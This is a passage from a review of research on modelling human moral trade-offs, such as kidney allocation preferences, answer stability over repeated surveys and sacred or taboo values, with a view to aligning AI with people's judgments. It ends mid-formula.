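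Fitting the wrong model also removed most of the Bayesian method's advantage over random questions. When respondents followed if-then rules but the software fitted a weighted sum, the method was only marginally better after 30 comparisons with many features, and no better with few. It still helped when only a few features interacted. Its advantage shrank as respondents used more features that were missing from the software's model.

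The effect of noise depended on its source. In one version, respondents worked out both scores correctly but then made random errors, which changed their choice mainly when the scores were close. Bayesian active learning still beat random questions, even with a lot of this noise, which is the kind Bradley-Terry assumes. In the other version, respondents' weights varied slightly from question to question, and active learning had almost no advantage. Choosing questions carefully will therefore not help much if a respondent's answers vary because their priorities shift between questions.

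These results come from simulations, so they show what could go wrong but not how often. If investigators expect respondents' answers to become more stable as they go, Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding the first few or giving recent ones more weight. Both remedies require investigators to know about the problem beforehand. An easy precaution is to include some randomly chosen questions and leave their answers out of the fitting. If the weights predict these answers badly, something is wrong with the model or the respondent is inconsistent.

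Newer methods use different criteria for choosing questions. Ambiguous comparisons tend to get unreliable answers, so *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) proposes choosing questions that are informative but that people can answer with confidence. In medicine, *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes asking clinicians only about the trade-offs that determine which treatment is better for a particular group of patients. This saves clinicians' time, but the resulting weights may be a poor guide to any other decision.

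### How people say they decide

The interview study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* tests whether people add up weighted features at all. The interviewers asked 20 members of the US public to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which features should count, then explained their choices in three comparisons. The interviewers tailored the first comparison to each participant, so that two features the participant cared about favoured different patients. The other two came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, in which many people had changed their answers to those comparisons.

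One of those comparisons resembles the invented example above. Patient A would gain 10 years and has a dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and has none, though they also differ in other ways. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A. One of the twelve reasoned that ten years could mean leaving behind a young adult rather than a child, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another participant found the choice very difficult and decided by years of life. A third thought the pros and cons cancelled out and decided by time on the waiting list.

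Half of the participants treated a feature in a way that a fixed weight cannot capture, such as by applying a threshold. Three cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Some ignored small differences, such as a two-year difference in waiting time, even in a feature they considered important.

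A threshold can make an exchange rate meaningless. Suppose a respondent gives a weight of 0.10 to each year of life and a flat 1.0 to having dependents, however many. The first dependent is then worth ten years, and a second adds nothing. An investigator who fits a weighted sum might get a rate of seven years per dependent, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

Participants also changed the weight of one feature depending on another. Two said dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was. Another gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in the previous one, because the patients were closer in other respects. Some participants ranked the features and looked at a lower one only when the patients were close on the one above it. Someone who follows such a ranking strictly has no exchange rate between the features, since no number of dependents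 would make up for a large difference in years of life.

While explaining their reasons, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One first said that working hours should not matter, then began using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. No fixed set of weights can describe both positions. Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

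However, some of the interviews support the additive model. Four participants gave patients points for their advantages, and one of them gave extra weight to dependents and years of life, which is close to a weighted sum. When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said that assigning weights and adding them up best matched their own, though they could give only relative, not exact, weights.

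The researchers acknowledge that people's explanations may also differ from what drove their choices. Each person made only three comparisons, two of them selected for being difficult, so the study cannot show how well a weighted sum would predict a participant's choices across a normal range of patients. The study gives good reason to doubt that the model describes how people think, but the model could still predict what they choose.

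### Processing features before adding them

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, respond to the interviews by keeping the addition and changing what gets added. Their model has two stages. In the first, it applies a separate "editing rule" to each feature, which it learns from the person's choices. In the second, it combines the edited features, for example with the Bradley-Terry formula:

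ln [P(A) / P(B)] = the sum, over all features, of *h*(A's value) − *h*(B's value)

Here *h* is the editing rule for a given feature. If every rule multiplies its feature by a fixed weight, the result is the ordinary weighted sum. For someone who cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many, *h* would be 0 for none and the same positive number for one, two or three. The researchers also let one feature change the rules for the others, so years of life can matter less for patients with dependents. They required each rule to be monotonic, meaning more of a feature must always count in the same direction or make no difference.

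They tested the model on the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected, fitting a separate model to each participant. There were over 300 usable answers per person. The researchers fitted the models to 70% of each person's answers and predicted the rest. They also created five artificial decision-makers who followed rules reported in the interviews. The table shows the average share of choices that each model predicted correctly:

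| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Artificial decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural network computing the scores | 90% | 78% | 77% |

The model described earlier in this section is the weighted sum in the second row, although Cousins and colleagues label the last row "Bradley-Terry". For real people, the weighted sum came within a percentage point of the two-stage model. The two-stage model's four-point advantage on the artificial decision-makers shows that it can pick up thresholds and similar rules when they exist, but not that the human participants used them.

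The near tie may have arisen partly because the features had so few levels. In the first study, patients had zero, one or two dependents and would gain one, two or three decades of life. With only three points, a straight line often approximates a threshold well enough. The researchers also removed the comparisons that Boerstler and colleagues had repeated, because these were not a random sample. In many of the remaining pairs, which were random, most of the important features probably favoured the same patient, so almost any sensible weights would predict the choice.

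The stronger case for the two-stage model is that it reveals more about how someone may be deciding. In the model fitted to one participant, having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and years of life counted only for patients with no dependents. The weighted sum showed neither pattern, although its accuracy was similar (76%, against 78% for the two-stage model). An investigator who relied on the weighted sum would have reported a single exchange rate between dependents and years for someone who apparently had none.

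Nobody asked this participant whether the description was right, and Cousins and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to check whether people understand and trust these models. The model also idealises people by assuming that the order in which the patients appear makes no difference and that preferences never run in a circle. It deals with the thresholds and interactions from the interviews, but not with the changes of mind, because it does not allow for someone revising their rules partway through the survey.

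How much this matters depends on how the weights are used. When Freedman and colleagues used their weights in a simulated kidney exchange, the exact numbers made little difference beyond the order in which they ranked the patients. That order considerably raised or lowered the chances of patients in pairs with hard-to-match blood types. But the weights only broke ties between solutions with the same number of transplants. A hospital that adopted a rule of five years per dependent would be relying on the exact number.

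### Letting people correct the weights

Even a flexible model has to infer which differences between two options led to a choice. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably liked the small classes, but Brown also comes first alphabetically, and nothing in a standard Bradley-Terry model makes one explanation more plausible than the other. The problem is worse with dilemmas written in ordinary prose, which the researchers represented with 4,096 numbers each.

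Researchers used a language model to find ten dimensions on which everyday moral dilemmas differ, such as privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. In an experiment, 450 people each made 20 choices about which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. Weights on these ten dimensions predicted choices 8.1 percentage points more accurately than weights on ten random ones. Some participants also saw, after each choice, what the model had inferred about their values. Letting them delete inferences they disagreed with improved accuracy by a further 4.5 points, while letting them adjust the strength of each inference improved it by 2.3. The corrections helped most when the model had data on only a few choices.

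In a parallel experiment on films, deleting inferences did not improve the predictions, but participants still preferred the profiles that included their corrections. People can therefore approve of a description of their values that predicts their choices no better than the one it replaced. Investigators who ask for corrections should also hold back some choices to test the corrected descriptions.

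## Close calls and answers that change on repetition

The Bradley-Terry model gives a respondent's chance of choosing one patient over another, so it also implies how often the respondent will repeat an answer. Suppose the chance of choosing A is *p* every time, and one answer does not affect the next. The respondent then picks A on both of two occasions with probability *p*², and B on both with probability (1 − *p*)²:

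P(same answer twice) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Take again the invented respondent who gives a weight of 0.10 to each year of life and 0.50 to each dependent:

| Patient A compared with patient B | Score gap | Chance of choosing A | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 more years, two fewer dependents | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 more years, one fewer dependent | 0.5 | 0.62 | 53% |
| 19 more years, two more dependents | 2.9 | 0.95 | 90% |

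In the second row the respondent prefers A, yet repeats an answer hardly more often than someone tossing a coin would. Answers become dependable only when one option is far ahead. The simplest explanation for why some dilemmas get different answers on repetition is that they are close calls, in which the two options score nearly the same for the person answering. Which dilemmas are close calls can differ from person to person. The first row is a tie for this respondent, but someone who gave dependents no weight would choose A 73% of the time.

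### Six comparisons over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies in which participants chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the positions of the patients and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They meant three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial.

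In the second study, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the easy comparisons and 85.8% to 87.9% on the controversial ones. A person who is 86% stable would give different answers about 24% of the time if asked the same question twice. That is still much more stable than guessing. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on this measure, not 50%, because one answer usually comes up more often by luck.

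Individual participants varied widely around the averages. On each controversial comparison, about a quarter to two-fifths of participants never changed their answer, while a few gave each answer equally often. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed never changed their answer on any of the six comparisons.

In two of the three easy comparisons in the second study, one patient was at least as good as the other on every feature, so these were not really dilemmas. The 99% stability of the answers shows that participants were paying attention, but not that a dilemma can have a stable answer. The first study offers better evidence because two of its comparisons turned out less controversial than planned. In one, participants chose between a patient with two serious past crimes and no children and a patient with two children and no crimes who used to have two alcoholic drinks a day. They chose the second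 patient 92% of the time, with 95% stability. In the other, where alcohol again counted against the more popular patient, stability was 94%. Both choices involved a sacrifice, though evidently a small one for most participants.

One of the controversial comparisons in the second study was between a patient with a dependent and a patient who would live ten years longer. The same choice later divided the interviewees in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Across all sessions of the second study, participants chose the patient with a dependent 53% of the time. If each participant had chosen that patient with a probability of 0.53 every time, their answers would have been about 60% stable. They were 86% stable, so most of the division came from disagreement between people with fairly settled views.

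Of the 30 people recruited for the first study, 17 answered all 600 questions, as did 29 of the 82 recruited for the second. The researchers analysed data from the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least 300 questions, and discarded any session in which a participant failed an attention check. People who keep coming back are probably more conscientious than those who leave, and they may have developed a routine after hundreds of similar questions. Both are reasons to expect the general public to change their answers more often, although fatigue may have made the participants less consistent than people who answer a short survey. The participants also had no personal stake in the outcome, unlike doctors or patients.

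### Haste, complexity or closeness

Rushing does not seem to explain the changes. When Boerstler and colleagues kept only answers that took at least nine seconds, average stability in the second study was 92.1%, compared with 93.1% for all answers. On the controversial comparisons, answers that differed from a participant's usual choice took longer than those that matched it. In the comparison that divided the interviewees, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. Accidental selections are also an unlikely cause, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time on the repeated comparisons.

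Answers can be stable even when patients differ in many ways. The patients differed on all five features in one of the easy comparisons and in the three controversial ones, but stability was 99% for the easy one and below 88% for the controversial ones. With only six comparisons, the researchers could not rule out some effect of complexity, such as people losing track of the differences.

Closeness was a better predictor. The researchers fitted weights to each participant's answers and used them to calculate the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial comparisons, participants with a larger gap gave more stable answers. The rank correlation was 0.54; a correlation of 1 would mean that ranking participants by gap and by stability gave the same order.

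But part of this association comes from the method. The researchers fitted the weights to all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated comparisons, which made up a fifth of the questions in the second study. Picking A ten times and B ten times pulls the two fitted scores together, whatever made the person waver, while picking A all 20 times pushes them apart. So the gap between the scores partly reflects the same stability it is supposed to explain.

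Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem in a larger kidney study by estimating the score gap only from comparisons that they did not repeat. Each extra unit of gap still went with about four percentage points more stability. Their measure has a different weakness, because someone who answers erratically throughout gets small weights, which make every comparison look close for that person. They reduced this weakness by allowing for differences between participants. Boerstler and colleagues had dealt with it more directly, by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Since each study avoids the other's main weakness, the association is probably real. Neither study varied the gap for a given person while holding everything else fixed, so they do not prove that closeness causes answers to change. If it does, active learning that looks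 for near ties will tend to collect the least stable answers.

People who change their answers on close calls have not necessarily changed their values. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who regards two patients as equal can pick a different one each day while following the same strategy. The choice still matters to the patients, because it determines who gets the kidney. Nearly tied scores may also hide a conflict between two strong priorities.

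### Comparing sessions

Six comparisons are a small sample of the choices a person might face, so Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session's answers. They then checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice across every possible pair of patients, which came to 5.76 million comparisons in the second study.

Even a perfectly consistent person would produce slightly different models, because the sessions contain different random comparisons. To find out how different, the researchers simulated respondents who always followed a fixed rule. The rule gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, then by years of life gained, and so on. The table shows average agreement in the second study:

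| Models compared | Random forest (allows thresholds and interactions) | Logistic regression (weighted sum) |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of the simulated rule | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Different sessions of the same person | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 73.4% | 77.7% |

About 11 points of disagreement between sessions would therefore have appeared even if participants had followed a fixed rule. The participants showed a further seven to nine points, which the researchers take as evidence that people changed how they decided from one session to the next. But wavering on close calls could produce the same result. A person with fixed weights and some randomness would give a few untypical answers in each session, so the models fitted to those answers would agree less than models fitted to the simulated rule, which has no randomness. A simulation with fixed weights and realistic noise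 would be a fairer comparison.

The table also probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, which it puts at only five or six points. The researchers compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, which could mean 600 answers, but compared one person's sessions using models fitted to no more than 60 answers each. Models fitted to so few answers are less precise, which lowers the agreement between them even if the person hasn't changed.

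### Values that fluctuate

The Bradley-Terry model describes how often answers vary but doesn't explain what happens in a person's mind. Psychological Value Theory, which builds on a 2016 paper by Dale Cohen and M. Ahn, offers an explanation. Cohen and Quinlan write in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems* that people's sense of what something is worth fluctuates even when the thing itself hasn't changed. The value a person places on an astronaut's life is therefore a spread of quantities rather than a single number. That spread may barely overlap with the one for a thief but overlap heavily with the one for a judge.

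On this theory, a person facing a choice repeatedly samples a value for each option. Each pair of samples moves them one step towards the option with the higher value, and they answer once one option is far enough ahead. Cohen and Quinlan call this process a random walk. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose a person answers once one option is five steps ahead. If the astronaut beats the thief in 90% of samples, the person will choose the astronaut almost every time, after about six samples on average. If the astronaut beats the judge in only 60% of samples, the person will need about 19 samples on average and will choose the astronaut 88% of the time. Overlap between the options' values therefore makes answers slower and less stable, the same combination that Boerstler and colleagues found in kidney choices.

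Cohen and his colleagues measure these values without using choices. They tell people that a chimpanzee is worth 1,000 points and ask them to value other things in proportion. Each person gives one estimate per item, and the researchers treat the spread of estimates across the group as the spread within any one person.

The 2016 paper, *A Subjective Utilitarian Theory of Moral Judgment*, applied the idea to moral choices. A later paper, *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, tested whether values estimated from American students would predict the choices of students in Britain and China. Participants read that one person was about to die and could be saved only if they caused the death of another. In two of the three experiments, the options were groups of up to 53 people. When the random walk used the overlap in the American values, it accounted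 for 88% of the variation in average choices and response times among 32 British students who chose between individuals. For groups, the figure was 91% among 58 British students and 93% among 39 Chinese students. The difference in group size was a much worse predictor. Among the British students, it accounted for 34% of the variation in choices and almost none of the variation in response times.

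The model fit the Chinese results only when the random walk started 57% of the way from the midpoint to the "do nothing" boundary. Without this adjustment, it accounted for just 32% of the variation. Cohen and Quinlan compare such a bias to giving one runner a head start. The bias also changes which dilemmas are close calls. Someone reluctant to intervene will find it fairly easy to choose between two people they value equally, since they can do nothing, and will waver when they value the person about to die considerably more than the bystander.

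The percentages are impressive, but they describe averages. The researchers grouped the answers by degree of overlap and adjusted four or five parameters to fit the results, so the percentages do not mean that the theory predicts nine out of ten individual answers. The researchers also did not measure whether the same person would repeat an answer.

Pooling people's values causes another problem. If half of a group firmly values a nun above a soldier and the other half firmly values the soldier above the nun, the pooled estimates will overlap heavily, and the theory will predict that everyone wavers when no one does. Cohen and his colleagues assume that values are similar from person to person. This may be a reasonable approximation for astronauts and thieves, but it fails for the kidney comparison that split participants almost evenly, since each of them mostly stuck to one answer.

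*Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* supports the close-call explanation without assuming that everyone has the same values. The Rasch model comes from ability testing, where it predicts the chance of a correct answer from the difference between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Here "ability" is a person's tendency to give utilitarian answers, and "difficulty" is how strongly a dilemma discourages such answers. Across five data sets, people took longest when the two matched, whether they said yes or no.

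This symmetry challenges the dual-process theory associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene. On that theory, slow reasoning favours sacrificing one person to save several, while a fast emotional reaction opposes it, so different processes should produce the two answers. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, add that an even split between "yes" and "no" need not mean that half the respondents reason in one way and half in the other. A single process that often makes errors could produce the same split. They are defending their own theory, but this point doesn't depend on it, because an answer that a person might reverse next week is weak evidence of how that person reasons.

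An investigator calculating how close a dilemma is also has to consider what happens to the people in it. In *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, Engelmann and Waldmann told participants stories in which an action helps one group and kills ten members of another. In one, a prime minister diverts a river to a village and leaves another village to die of thirst. The 432 participants included in the analysis found the action far more justified when it saved the first group from death than when it improved the lives of a group already doing well. This difference had a larger effect than whether the action helped one individual or a hundred. Cohen and Ahn's version of the theory cannot explain this, because it gives the villagers the same value whether the action saves them or improves their lives. Engelmann and Waldmann propose comparing the value of the villagers' condition with and without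 the action, and found initial support for this.

### Noise or a changed mind

When a respondent gives a different answer a week later, they may have found the options almost equally good and could have chosen either, or they may have reconsidered. Averaging the two answers makes sense in the first case, but in the second it could produce weights that the person never held. Two answers are not enough to tell which happened. Asking a third time helps, as in Converse's study of political opinions, because a reasoned change of mind should usually last.

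In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart, on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it". The analysis covers 288 people for the first two rounds and 241 for the third.

About half of the ratings changed between the first two rounds, and 14% of all ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment. Across the six dilemmas, 46% of participants never reversed and another 33% reversed on only one. Researchers who use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not would therefore put about one person in seven in the opposite category if they repeated the test a week later.

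The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66 on average. Psychologists often treat 0.70 as adequate for a questionnaire, but a correlation can be a misleading measure of stability. It measures whether the people who gave the highest ratings the first time also did so the second time, so it depends on how much people differ from one another. The dilemma about the surgeon and the organs had the fewest reversals (8%), but a correlation of only 0.61. A dilemma about smothering a crying baby to save a group in hiding had more reversals (12%) and a higher correlation (0.74). Nearly everyone rejects the surgeon's killing, which probably explains the lower correlation, because a few changed ratings are enough to disturb the ranking when most people agree.

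Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found few signs that people had changed their minds for reasons. If the changes had been reasoned, people who changed their answer in the second round should mostly have kept their new view in the third. Instead, those who had reversed on a dilemma had about five times the odds of reversing again. Close calls would produce this pattern, because someone who is nearly undecided will remain so. Answers were also slightly more consistent over the last interval, with an average correlation of 0.74 and reversals in 12% of cases, so some participants' views may have been stabilizing.

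When the researchers asked people directly, almost half said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, but only 16% said they had changed their mind as a result. These people accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. That figure may overstate how many reversals came from a deliberate change of mind, because it includes all of their reversals, and they may have reconsidered only one dilemma. On the other hand, people do not always know why their judgments change. Tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness did not help predict who would change their answers, apart from two very weak effects in opposite directions, and one of the questionnaires was unreliable.

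Even if most changes did not come from reasoning, they may have had other causes, such as a participant being tired in one session and alert in the next. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not measure such influences, so "noise" here includes anything unrelated to the dilemma that varied from week to week.

### Drift in kidney choices

Keswani and colleagues looked for lasting changes in how people allocate kidneys. They recruited 1,410 participants for up to five sessions, about two days apart, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three, of whom only 132 completed all five. Each session again had 60 comparisons, with six repeated twice per session, but patients now had eight features. In two of the repeated comparisons, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, the features split four to four. The average rate at which answers changed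 ranged from 6% to 20% across comparisons and was lowest for the seven-to-one pairs.

The researchers fitted a model to each session and found that agreement between sessions fell slightly as the interval grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). If participants had only been wavering around fixed weights, sessions a week apart should have agreed as much as sessions two days apart. The decline therefore suggests that the weights themselves drifted, but not much, at least over two weeks.

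They then divided participants into four groups, according to whether their repeated answers and their session models were more or less stable than the median:

| Repeated answers | Session models | Participants | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the main one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Used more features at first, then also relied more on the main one |
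| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change in weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and shifted weight between them |

People in the third group seem to have settled priorities but answer noisily. The fourth group is harder to interpret, because a model fitted to 60 erratic answers will vary between sessions even if the person's priorities do not. Keswani and colleagues report that the shift in these participants' weights grew strongly over time, but their measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only increase. Better evidence of a shift comes from predicting later answers. For this group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors the further ahead they predicted, which would not happen if the answers were only noisy. For models trained on the second session, the trend was not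 quite statistically significant.

Participants with less stable answers were also harder to predict overall. When the researchers fitted a separate neural network to each person's answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn scores into choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the fourth group than in the first. The gap was only five points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but it did worse than the individual models in every group. Some of the extra error comes from the participants' own inconsistency. If someone chooses patient A with a probability of 0.62, even a model that estimates this probability exactly will predict the wrong choice 38% of the time.

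The first two groups raise a different problem, because their answers were stable but their decisions became simpler. They may have been tired and taking a shortcut, in which case their early answers are the better guide to their values. Or they may have been working out what mattered most to them, in which case the later answers are better. When they described their priorities at the end, they still rated several features as important that had hardly affected their choices. This hints at a shortcut, although the difference from the other groups was only borderline significant. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, cannot show why a person changed.

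## Values that people refuse to trade

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people give the same answer every time when one option scores far above the other. But they may also do so because they refuse to compare the options. Someone who believes that a kidney must never go to the highest bidder will reject both $10,000 and $10 million. These consistent answers show only that the person's price, if there is one, is above $10 million.

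A sacred value, or protected value, is one that a person says must not be traded for certain other goods. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines it as a value that a community treats as infinitely important and therefore impossible to compare with ordinary goods.

A routine trade-off is between two ordinary goods, such as a higher salary and a shorter commute. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against money or convenience. In one of Tetlock and colleagues' scenarios, for example, a hospital director can pay $1 million for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or spend the money on equipment and salaries. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, as in another version of the scenario, where the director has one liver and two dying boys. People often object to a taboo trade-off before they consider the details. Fiske and Tetlock observe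 in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked what their children are worth in money find the question offensive, not merely hard.

### Easy but unpleasant

Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, tested how these choices feel to the person making them. In one taboo scenario, students at the University of Zurich imagined running a village that could afford either flood protection or improvements to the look of its square. In a tragic scenario, they ran a company that could pay for either safety at work or environmental protection. The routine scenario concerned a job offer.

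In the first experiment, 84 students each answered one scenario of each type, and the researchers analysed 83 of them. In the second, 130 students answered two scenarios each online, which left 223 usable responses after some data failed to transfer. The second experiment measured difficulty with five questions instead of one, and emotion with a standard mood questionnaire. Higher numbers mean more difficulty or more negative emotion:

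| Trade-off | Difficulty, first experiment (1–7) | Negative emotion, first experiment (1–7) | Difficulty, second experiment (1–7) | Negative emotion, second experiment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.34 | 3.28 | 3.11 | 2.07 |
| Routine | 2.89 | 2.90 | 3.77 | 1.86 |
| Tragic | 5.25 | 4.75 | 4.64 | 2.74 |

Tragic choices were the hardest and most unpleasant in both experiments. Taboo choices were easier than routine ones but felt slightly worse, although this difference in emotion was not statistically significant in the second experiment. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a rule of thumb, so that when only one option involves such a value, people can choose it without weighing anything else.

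The results also fit a simpler explanation, that students found flood protection an easy choice because it is worth far more than a prettier square, as the Bradley-Terry model would predict. Students heavily favoured the sacred option in the taboo scenarios, with average answers between 1.3 and 2.1 on a scale where 1 meant clearly in favour of it. Their preferences about the job were less extreme. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a routine choice that was just as one-sided. In the taboo scenarios, the options meant to be sacred also averaged below 5 out of 7 on the researchers' measure of sacredness, so many students may not have held an absolute value.

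A study with more scenarios suggests that people find a question easy when they have an extreme opinion either way. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) gave 248 people descriptions of proposals such as selling unwanted puppies to laboratories, drawn from a set of 22. People found the worst and the most acceptable proposals easy to think about, and the ones in between hard.

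An easy answer therefore doesn't show whether the respondent weighed the values or refused to. These two studies also don't show that refusals are stable, since neither asked people the same question again on another day. There is some evidence that answers are consistent across wordings. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, framing didn't affect people with strong protected values, but it had robust effects on people with few such values.

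### How firm refusals are

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that these values come from rules about actions. People who hold them care about whether they take part in a transaction, not only about its results. For example, people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would make no difference to the company or to anyone else. If the value is such a rule, the amount of damage should matter little, because cutting down a small forest breaks the rule just as cutting down a large one does.

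People with protected values are only partly insensitive to consequences. They say more often than others that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. But when Baron and Spranca asked what people would pay to save endangered species, those with protected values still responded to the chance of success, though less than others did. The result may also depend on how the question is asked. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* tested insensitivity to quantity with two ways of eliciting preferences, and replicated the earlier finding with only one of them.

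Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people would keep such refusals when challenged. They interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. In 57% of their answers, the students expressed a protected value, saying that no benefit could justify the action. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that might. They thought of a counterexample for about half of their protected values, but gave up only 10% of the values.

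A later experiment with 63 people online found a larger effect. Among participants whom the researchers challenged on half of the items, the share of protected values on those items fell from 48% to 34%, while the share on the other items barely changed. However, most of the counterexamples would not help an analyst who needs an exchange rate between different goods. By the researchers' count, people with a protected value produced 33 counterexamples, and only nine of these named a different good. Twenty traded like for like, such as sacrificing one species to save several, and earlier questions about such sacrifices may have prompted these answers.

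People who refuse to trade a value may still accept a small risk to it. If losing a species is infinitely bad, then a one-in-ten-million chance of losing it is infinitely bad too, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. A person who places infinite value on the species should therefore refuse the risk whatever the benefit. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people, acting as government regulators, whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill a few consumers or wipe out a wild plant, among other harms. Some people said the wheat would be unacceptable if it caused any amount of a given harm. When the benefit was certain, they still approved it in 43% of cases if the chance of that harm was one in ten million, and in 7.5% if the chance was one in ten. Where people had not ruled out a harm in this way, the approval rates were 86% and 34%.

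People might treat one in ten million as zero, so the next experiment, with 52 people, varied the amount of harm as well. Participants with protected values accepted fewer actions as the number of occurrences rose from 1 to 125, and the effect was about as large as for unprotected values. At the smallest risk of a single occurrence, they accepted the action more than half the time, although they had said it should be allowed only if there was no chance of harm. In both experiments, the software stopped participants from rating a worse case above a better one, so careless variation in the ratings could only look like sensitivity to risk or amount. This probably exaggerates the effect somewhat.

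Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That describes the answers about small risks better than the answers to counterexamples, since the interviewed students kept nine in ten of their protected values when challenged. In another of their experiments, 50 people could qualify their answers by choosing from a list, which included accepting an action if it saved a life and allowing rare exceptions to a rule. In 38% of cases, they still said they could not imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable.

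People could often still choose between two protected values. In one experiment, participants imagined being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil rights laws. The 32 people with enough values of both kinds gave one programme priority in 53% of conflicts between protected values and 57% of those between unprotected values. But when the values were protected, they were about twice as likely to say that the choice could always be avoided (23% against 12%). This belief may be partly wishful thinking, and it could explain how someone can sincerely hold two absolute values that cannot both be honoured.

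### The cost of hesitating

People may also refuse a taboo trade-off because others would condemn them for considering it. Tetlock and colleagues asked 228 people to judge the hospital director in the liver scenarios. They varied whether the choice was taboo or tragic, whether the director found it easy or agonised over it, and which option the director chose. They combined ratings such as "immoral" and "foolish" into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

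When the director quickly decided to spend $1 million on the boy's transplant, average outrage was only 1.51. When the director decided this after long thought, it rose to 3.43. Spending the money on other hospital needs after long thought drew the most outrage, at 5.71. In the tragic version, deliberation instead lowered outrage, which averaged 3.18 when the director took a long time to choose between the boys and 4.37 when the director chose quickly.

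People who think carefully about a taboo trade-off in a survey are therefore doing something that others may hold against them. Some will refuse the trade-off in order to show what kind of person they are, whatever they would do as a hospital director. Tetlock and colleagues' participants were judging somebody else, so the experiment does not show how often people refuse for this reason.

Groups also differ in what they consider taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from political organisations and asked about buying and selling things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. These transactions drew much more outrage than paying for food or a house (4.48 against 2.68), but they hardly bothered the libertarians. An analyst therefore can't assume that everyone will regard a given trade-off as taboo.

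Refusals can soften when someone describes the choice differently. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once it is recast as a routine or tragic one. For instance, a hospital could describe its $1 million as the lives that better equipment would save. The liver experiment is consistent with this, since choosing the other boy drew less outrage than choosing the hospital's other needs (3.81 against 5.41). But the two versions offered different options, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. People who accept a trade-off after hearing it redescribed may have been swayed by rhetoric, or they may have learned that lives were at stake on both sides. Survey designers can reduce this ambiguity by telling everyone from the start what the money would otherwise buy.

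### Adding a penalty to the model

Some people dislike a taboo trade-off but will make it if the benefit is large enough. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, model this reluctance by adding a term to the usual weighted sum. For a choice between two health policies, the score of policy A is:

score(A) = *w*₁ × (change in deaths) + *w*₂ × (change in premium) + *τ* × taboo(A)

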